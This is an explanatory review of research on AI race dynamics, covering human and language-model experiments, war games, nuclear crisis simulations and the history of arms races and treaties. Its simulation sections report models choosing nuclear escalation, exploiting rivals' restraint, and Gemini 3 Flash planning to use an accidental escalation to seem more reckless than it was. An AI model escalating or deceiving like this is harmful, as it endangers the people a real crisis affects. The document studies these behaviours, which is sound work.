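The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, or £2, and tied players got 50 each.

A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the payoffs from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 60% version, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a loser faced none.

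Suppose that each player chooses one option and keeps to it. These are the player's expected earnings over the whole race:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both play Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Player alone plays Unsafe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Player alone plays Safe** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Both play Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt. In the 60% version, a player should choose Safe only if the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. In the 90% version, a 3% likelihood is enough.

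Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe. Someone who plays Unsafe once in nine rounds will beat a rival who always plays Safe, and even in the 90% version that player's risk of a setback is only 10%. Some Unsafe play therefore makes sense at every level of risk, but players should be much less tempted to play Unsafe in every round at 90% than at 60%.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onward, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble had no detectable effect. In the 10% version, which they added later, the rate was 64%, a modest but statistically significant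 difference.

Players had passed a comprehension test and could see their current risk on the screen, yet a large increase in danger did not make them more careful. This fits poorly with the single-play models, in which restraint becomes stable once the danger passes a threshold. *The Costs of Conflict* reports an experiment in which danger did change behaviour. People played a repeated game in which they first invested in arms and then chose whether to cooperate or fight. They cooperated nearly a third more when larger arsenals made fighting more destructive than when the destruction did not depend on arsenal size.

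### Copying a rival, and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. These analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm any such pattern.

Most clearly, players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient in the fullest regression is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which is an odds ratio of about 1.83. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 65% chance after a rival's Unsafe move. This estimate is for a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race.

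The effect is weaker, with an odds ratio of about 1.33 (p = 0.057), in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The direction is the same and fits the long record of experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which many people copy their opponent's last move. But the regressions can't prove that one player's move caused the other's next move, because both players' earlier choices influence everything that follows.

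The paper's title comes from a less robust result. After both players chose Safe in a round, each extra step of lead multiplied the odds of Unsafe play by 0.74 (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). The estimate is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

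The rules also gave players who were far behind a reason to be reckless. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose earned more in every round by choosing Unsafe and risked nothing. A country that is behind in AI can still be harmed if its own system fails.

Older contest experiments seem to point the other way. Sheremeta reports that weaker players in these experiments usually spend less when they face a stronger opponent. The two results are compatible because effort costs a weak player money, whereas an Unsafe move in this race gave a higher immediate payoff. A state with little chance of winning might therefore cut both its research budget and its safety standards.

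### Harm to others

Every player in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Measuring that would require a comparison group of people developing the same technology alone, because some people might choose the faster, better-paid option even without a rival.

A setback also wiped out only the winner's earnings, so the experiment didn't test the kind of shared harm in Gan's model of AI companies. Selfish players would have less reason for caution if others bore some of the harm from their mistakes, but players might try harder to reach an agreement if a rival's mistakes could ruin them.

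The players were individuals who couldn't negotiate and had only £2 to lose. A government has advisers, laws and diplomats, and far more at stake. These differences could make it more careful, but we can't assume so, because groups also overspend heavily in contests with each other.

In the experiment in *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021), two players earned money over several rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. Whoever had more weapons could pay to strike first, which destroyed the victim's ability to strike back and almost all of their ability to earn. A balance of power helped keep the peace, and deterrence was stronger when players couldn't see each other's weapons.

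Secrecy probably helped because a would-be attacker couldn't be sure of having more weapons. A state considering a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme might face the same uncertainty, though secrecy also makes agreements harder to verify.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*Humans Are More Diverse*). How such models behave matters because people increasingly ask them for advice and researchers use them in place of people in simulated international crises.

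In two-player races, the models played against copies of themselves. Pham and colleagues give a breakdown by risk for five of the seven. The last row of the table is the prediction of Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more:

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People (from round 2)** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
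| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Evolutionary model** | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The evolutionary model predicts almost no Unsafe play at 90%, but people played Unsafe far more often. The model matches their behaviour only if it includes a lot of random choice. The other two language models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 came closer to the theory than people did, playing Unsafe in nearly every decision at 10% and almost none at 90%. Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22% of its first five rounds, averaged over the three versions.

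GPT-5.4 nano's average was close to the human average, but that doesn't make it a good substitute for people. A rival's last move was the best predictor of people's next moves but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4 nano's. People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

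Changing the instructions' description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. A report that a model "chose" to race may therefore mostly reflect how the experimenters described its role.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race. It scored 22% on what the state would be after another move and 17% on expected payoffs. A model can therefore recite the rules and choose valid moves without tracking who is winning. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test, so it is unclear whether they kept score, though the stronger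 ones should find it easy over nine rounds.

Only GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano played races with three to five companies. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew, unlike the people who overspent more in larger contests. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, so these races can't isolate the effect of competition.

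### Which games language models cooperate in

In February 2026, Cobben, Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of dilemmas in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They started from a public catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks and had GPT-5.1 turn the suitable ones into short stories, each with the structure of a standard two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. After filtering, 1,535 stories remained.

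Fifteen language models each made a single choice for both sides of every story. Cobben and colleagues counted how often the two choices produced the highest combined payoff:

| Game | Stories | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 490 | 47% |
| **Chicken** | 379 | 77% |
| **Stag hunt** | 317 | 57% |
| **Coordination (both want to match)** | 180 | 80% |
| **Battle of the sexes (both want to match, but on different options)** | 141 | 47% |
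| **No conflict** | 28 | 100% |
| **All games** | 1,535 | 61% |

These averages combine models that behaved very differently. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual restraint 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date, but the gap shows that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of game.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored well partly because it was playing against itself, so its high score doesn't necessarily make it a good adviser. If one government followed Claude's advice while a rival followed Grok's, the first would usually hold back while the second raced. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the rate of best outcomes fell by six points on average, and the most cooperative models lost the most.

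Game theory predicts more cooperation in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash fit this prediction well, cooperating in 85% of stag hunts and 18% of prisoner's dilemmas. But five of the 15 models cooperated less in stag hunts, including GPT-5.2, which cooperated in 31% of stag hunts and 59% of prisoner's dilemmas. These five models seem to respond to something in the stories other than the incentives.

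The stories made models more cooperative. When Cobben and colleagues removed them and showed only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91% of the time on average. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories in the prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken reduced the rate of best outcomes by about 11 percentage points. A model that recommends restraint when an official describes a crisis in words might recommend racing if an analyst presents the same crisis as a table of payoffs.

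Cobben and colleagues then told six of the models about arrangements that might help the two sides cooperate. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the overall rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while a binding contract raised it by only three. In games of chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and messages between the players raised it to 26%. Once a model learned that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight ahead.

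## War games and crisis simulations

In a war game, people play the leaders of states, armies or companies and make decisions as an invented crisis unfolds. A facilitator works out the consequences of each decision and describes the new situation, and the players decide again. Players in many war games can invent their own moves, such as bribing a rival's engineers or blockading an island, whereas people in laboratory experiments on races choose from a few fixed moves.

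This freedom helps war games reveal ways a crisis could go wrong, but not how likely each one is. Designers pick a crisis because it is interesting, and players, rules and facilitators differ from game to game. If ten of 20 games end in war, the 50% rate applies only to those players and rules. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) adds that games give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, recommends running parallel control and treatment games. Such games can show that a new weapon changes players' decisions, but not how often real leaders will face those decisions.

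### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a war game about the AI race. It grew out of a looser role play that Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

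Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team picks two policy actions and divides up its research effort without seeing the other teams' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret afterwards. Research leads towards "radically transformative AI", which in the game means general AI or a set of services with similar abilities. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

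Gruetzemacher and colleagues report frequencies in words, without exact counts. Companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. In most games, governments also raced through their companies, by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships. In a large minority of games, the states raced directly, which often meant taking companies over. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait for safety reasons. No team took it, although some games included an earlier pause.

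Harm began well before that point. In one example, a score for global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, because governments had not solved the problems caused by earlier AI and the two powers had acted against each other. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized the island's chip factories. This slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

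Most of the fighting came at the end of the games. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system, and a few games included nuclear weapons. Intelligence Rising therefore supports the claim that a race does damage before general AI arrives, but also suggests that the danger of a preventive attack is greatest just before that point.

Cooperation had the best chance when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then signed a treaty with strict verification. A guarantee that both systems of government would survive, whoever developed the technology first, also helped, because the runner-up otherwise had reason to fear for its existence. Talks that began near the end of a game usually failed. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually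 broke it in secret.

Some of these results follow from the rules, because the designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted. The designers also wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and the players often knew how it was expected to go. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. Such players may race because they think companies would. But no team waited, which is more striking because these players also know the reasons to wait.

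The facilitators who ruled on the players' actions also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in record forms for only 17 games. They report that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so this portrayal is better evidence of their opinion of China than of how careful China is.

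### Weapons that react on their own

An older game, which Yuna Huh Wong led and described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), examined whether a crisis could escalate at machine speed if states let machines make military decisions at that speed. In the scenario, China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and every side has AI and autonomous systems.

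RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which players controlled how much autonomy their systems had and used different settings to signal resolve. The speed of those systems then caused escalation that the players hadn't intended. One plausible reason is that handing control to a machine looks resolute because it leaves leaders less room to back down, but it also leaves them less time to discover that a clash began by mistake.

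Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. They called the work exploratory, and a single game can't show how often such an accident would happen.

### Language models as national leaders

Later simulations put language models in the leader's role. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Models may still influence the assessments and options those humans receive.

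*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early test in which language models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, some got into arms races, and a few simulations ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, was the most aggressive.

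That test had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to language models. An earlier version of the paper reported considerable agreement between the experts and the models. But according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The experts faced fictional stakes too, so the lack of real stakes alone can't explain the difference.

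Both studies used models that are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times, and each model also played itself once. Every turn, both sides declared an intention and chose an action from a list of 30 that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the declared intention, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had decided.

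The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited nuclear strike or higher** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Threat to destroy cities or higher** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **All-out nuclear war** | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the first level in 95% of games. Payne describes this as nuclear use, but the figure may overstate it, because two of the higher steps on the list are threats, not attacks. Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, through a rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

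GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because its rivals learned to exploit its restraint. It won six of the eight games with deadlines, and its typical peak level of escalation rose from moving nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and giving a final nuclear warning. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged how it behaves under a deadline.

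### Why the models escalated

The rules of Payne's games rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. Some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which Payne finds alarming, but under this scoring a concession mostly gave territory away.

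The rules can't explain everything, because models facing the same rules behaved differently. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never escalated beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. When Claude Sonnet 4 played Gemini 3 Flash in the same scenario, the game escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns.

A small test by League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggests that the players' goals affect whether they escalate. Models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, setting their own aims and describing their moves freely. They avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. Each version was run only a few times, so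 this remains a hypothesis to test in a larger experiment. It is uncomfortable for governments in a race because they would probably give a model the goal of winning.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend actions for real countries in 151 expert-written scenarios, without putting the models in a contest, and collected 380,560 answers. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

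These rates look far lower than Payne's, but they are per decision, and the two sides in Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of such games would include it. A model that seems cautious in a single decision could still be dangerous in a long crisis.

Small changes to a question also affected the answers. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the question also said that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes much less often when asked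 to reason in Japanese instead of English.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as a way to reduce escalation. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with a small model, Mistral 7B. Telling it to think about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the score by 48%. The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had occurred about twice in every three simulations. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

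That conclusion goes too far for a test of one model in one scenario. The simulation also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the model's calmer behavior may have meant giving up those aims. Even if the instruction works well, a government that expects its rival to use an aggressive adviser may not want a gentle one.

The models, like the players of Intelligence Rising, may also be influenced by familiar stories about how such events unfold. In some Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Much of the writing about nuclear crises concerns threats and deterrence, so a model may escalate partly because escalation is what comes next in such texts. Running the model a thousand times would measure this bias precisely but would not remove it.

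OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models that Payne tested, so the exact rates are of little use as forecasts. The dependence on goals, deadlines and wording is more likely to last, because it has appeared in several generations of models from different companies. It can also matter in a real crisis, because an official asking for advice will probably mention a threat to the country and a shortage of time.

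### Mistakes, delegation and speed

The results of war games match game theory's predictions on several points. The runner-up in Intelligence Rising attacks to prevent a defeat it couldn't reverse, and treaties fail when cheating is easy. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour fits the theory that players abandon restraint when they know the last round is near, although the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming. These matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because the designers knew the theory and built much of it into the rules.

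Games are more informative when they include things that simple models leave out, such as mistakes. At least one accidental escalation occurred in 86% of Payne's games. The side responsible knew the escalation was an accident, but its rival saw only the action. Some of the AI models playing then planned to exploit the confusion. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reasoned that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and decided to use that reputation to secure its gains.

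Such accidents are a serious problem for a grim trigger, under which a single breach ends the truce for good. Suppose each of two states has a 5% chance per round, the lowest rate in Payne's games, of an accident that looks like cheating. Their truce then has only a 36% chance of surviving ten rounds, even if both sides want to keep it. A lasting truce needs temporary punishments and a way for states to explain accidents.

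Simple models also treat a state as a single player that chooses each of its moves. But in RAND's game, leaders chose a setting and machines made the moves. In Payne's, a language model made every decision, and its behaviour changed with the deadline. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that defence planners could rely on fragile AI recommendations whose reasoning they can't inspect. Two governments that prefer restraint could therefore still end up in conflict because of systems neither fully understands.

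Fast responses deter cheating but make mistakes more dangerous. They help sustain restraint in the repeated games of Abraham and colleagues, but the players in RAND's game got into trouble because their systems responded too quickly. Fast detection helps in both cases, but an automatic response also punishes accidents before anyone can explain them.

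## The historical record of arms races and preventive attacks

The record of past arms races is a better test of what states do under pressure than any simulation, because leaders faced real enemies and no facilitator could stop the conflict. But that record concerns battleships, missiles and reactors, and readers can learn little from it about AI unless states compete over AI in a similar way.

### Whether AI competition is an arms race

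In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre argues that AI competition between states is not an arms race. He compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which are general-purpose technologies that armies use but are not weapons themselves. A country can still lose badly by adopting such a technology late. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing and Europe had about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had industrialised and its share was 62%, while China's was 6%.

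Scharre's other objection is about spending and relies on the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. *Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) reserved the term for rivals of roughly comparable strength that both raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Spending normally grew 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in a race it grew more than 10%, and sometimes 20% to 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget.

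That figure is a share of the budget, while Wallace's test is about growth. If AI spending doubled every year for three years and the rest of the budget stayed the same, AI would still account for less than 6% of the total.

American plans have also changed since Scharre wrote. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for about $1.5 trillion for the next fiscal year, 44% more than the year before. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", about 7% of the request. According to DefenseScoop (2026), officials said $53.6 billion was for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics". These categories are broader than AI, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Scharre's 0.7%.

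Congress may approve much less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a bill that is not yet law, includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the bill's total as the largest annual sum of its kind in American history, adjusted for inflation, but only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

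Wallace's test also requires abnormal growth on both sides. China's announced military budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, above the normal range but below the level of a race. So the two countries are not clearly in an arms race by this definition, although the full American budget request would take the United States well past the threshold for a year. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that AI was roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget and that the real competition was over which side could adopt it successfully.

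A competition can still be a race in the broader sense that fear of a rival changes its pace. Lawfare quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But militaries sometimes hurry for reasons other than a rival. Scharre describes how the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

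Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) review Scharre's argument in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which examines whether smaller wars make a war between great powers more likely. They are nearly certain that the war in Ukraine has sped up military AI. One Ukrainian system picks out about 12,000 Russian targets a week from drone footage, and other countries have moved money into autonomous weapons after seeing the results.

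Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have made massed tank attacks ruinously expensive, and a technology that favours the defender should make war less attractive. Some of the new spending may also be ordinary modernisation. They therefore call the added risk "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

### How often arms races have led to war

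Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers and found that those preceded by an arms race nearly always ended in war, while the others almost never did. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, a reply with the same main title, criticised how Wallace had classified the cases and measured the races, and found a much weaker link. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. The last row of the table is one of those tests:

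| | Disputes during an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Much of the difference between Wallace and Diehl comes from the two world wars. Wallace counted each pair of opponents separately, so a single war could supply many of the 23 cases. Wallace's index also multiplied the two sides' spending growth rates. If one state's spending grew by 25% a year and its rival's by a normal 4%, the pair would get the same score as two states growing by 10% each, although only the second pair is racing.

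Diehl's difference is small enough to be due to chance, but Sample found a significant link with every measure and every list of disputes, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars barely changed the result. Wallace was probably right that disputes during arms races are more likely to become wars, but far off about how much more likely. In Sample's test, disputes during arms races were about three times as likely as others to become wars, but nearly three-quarters of them did not.

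The table counts disputes rather than arms races, so the 26% is also not the chance that an arms race ends in war. The table leaves out races that never produced a serious dispute, and it can count a race with five disputes five times. The percentages are hard to apply to nuclear powers, because Sample later found that the link held before the Second World War but not after it.

### Correlation and cause

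In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by asking why arms races and war are linked. Arms races might cause war directly or indirectly, or something else might cause both. Rivalry is the obvious candidate, since states that hate and fear each other are more likely both to arm and to fight.

Rivalry alone could produce figures much like Sample's. In a hypothetical set of 200 disputes, 100 are between bitter rivals and 100 are between milder opponents. Whether or not the two sides are racing, 30% of the bitter disputes and 5% of the mild ones end in war. But 80 of the bitter disputes happen during an arms race, compared with 20 of the mild ones. Of the 100 disputes during a race, 24 bitter ones and one mild one become wars, or 25%. Of the other 100, six bitter ones and four mild ones do, or 10%. Disputes during a race end in war two and a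 half times as often, even though arms races have no effect in this example.

Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison removed part of this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by comparing rivals only with other rivals and by identifying arms races from military spending and manpower, without looking at whether a dispute had occurred. Rivals in an arms race were still more likely than other rivals to get into disputes and to go to war.

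But some rivalries are more bitter than others, and a government that has already decided on war will arm for it first. In that case the arms race is a warning sign of war, not its cause. Wallace also made the more modest claim that arms races were at the very least an early warning of escalation.

The naval race between Britain and Germany, the most famous arms race before the First World War, shows how hard it is to tell whether an arms race caused a war. It had largely cooled by 1912, when Germany began to give priority to its army, but a crisis in the Balkans led to war two years later. The naval race may still have contributed by making British leaders see Germany as a threat, an indirect effect of the kind Crescenzi and Diehl wanted researchers to test.

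Kempkey and colleagues conclude from later research that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry. The United States and China were rivals before AI became important, so this conclusion suggests that an AI arms race between them would be especially dangerous. It also implies that slowing AI down would leave much of the danger in place, because the two countries would still disagree about Taiwan.

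### The price of a race without a war

An arms race can be negative-sum even if the racers never fight. In *Atomic Audit* (1998), Stephen Schwartz and colleagues calculated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on nuclear weapons and related programmes between 1940 and 1996, an average of nearly $100 billion a year.

Nuclear weapons may have prevented a third world war, so not all of this should be counted as waste. Their cost is better compared with that of a cheaper arsenal that would have deterred equally well. The United States had about 31,000 warheads at its peak in the 1960s and has about 5,000 now, with no obvious loss of deterrence. Most of the warheads it built to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, or to catch up with imagined Soviet forces, probably added very little safety.

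An arms race can also make war worse for both sides. As Scharre notes, Germany developed poison gas for the First World War partly because it feared French work on similar weapons. Both sides then used gas, which caused much suffering and gave neither a significant military advantage.

The superpowers never fought each other openly in the Cold War, but that doesn't prove their arms race was safe, because they may have been lucky. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the outcome to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders could talk to each other, had hours to make decisions, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. AI could leave leaders less time to decide.

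### Treaties that held for a time, and one that did not

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 in total tonnage, and all five countries largely stopped building new battleships for ten years. The agreement, with extensions, lasted until the end of 1936. By then Japan had refused to keep accepting a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain.

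Battleships suited a treaty because they took years to build and were very hard to hide. In repeated-game terms, a rival could notice cheating and respond before the cheater gained much. But the navies moved their competition to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements in 1972. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted each side's defences against missiles, so that neither could hope to strike first and survive the reply. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each side used satellites to check the other's compliance. The freeze didn't cover warheads, so both sides then put more of them on each missile.

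The ABM Treaty also survived a serious violation. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar in Siberia where the treaty did not allow one. It protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down. Under a grim-trigger strategy, the United States would have abandoned the treaty as soon as it discovered the violation. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

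The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it under the cover of a civilian biotechnology organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

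Unilateral restraint does little to reassure a rival that cannot verify it. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, but this did not persuade the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, wrote that he had believed the American programme was continuing in secret.

In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some weapons are easier to limit than others. Military ships and aircraft look different from civilian ones, so outsiders can count them without learning much else. In biology and AI, military and civilian work look almost identical, so inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing secrets. By this reasoning, AI has more in common with biological weapons, whose treaty failed, than with ships and aircraft.

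The failure did the United States less harm than it might have, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack during the two decades when the country had no biological weapons and the Soviet Union was building them. This fits Jervis's view that states find restraint easier when they can survive being cheated. A government won't accept the same risk if it believes a rival with slightly better AI could conquer it.

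### What brings a race to an end

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), by George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson, examines how states might end or ease an arms race. A state can hold back and hope that its rival does the same, respond to each of the rival's moves without a formal agreement, or negotiate. All three can fail if a state cannot see clearly what its rival is doing, because it may then punish a rival that has kept its word.

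Arms limits can also fail because at least one side prefers a race to mutual restraint, even if it could be certain that the other would keep its promise. Downs and colleagues call this deadlock, and better verification does not solve it. Japan was close to this position by the mid-1930s, because its leaders no longer wanted the limits even if everyone obeyed them.

Deadlock ends when the states in a race change what they want. Germany slowed its naval building because it was more afraid of the French and Russian armies. The nuclear race eased in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and had come to see the United States as less of a threat. In AI, a government that expects a race to bring rapid growth and little danger is in a deadlock with everyone who wants to slow down. A serious accident or evidence that the growth will not come might change its mind.

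### Why a state might strike first

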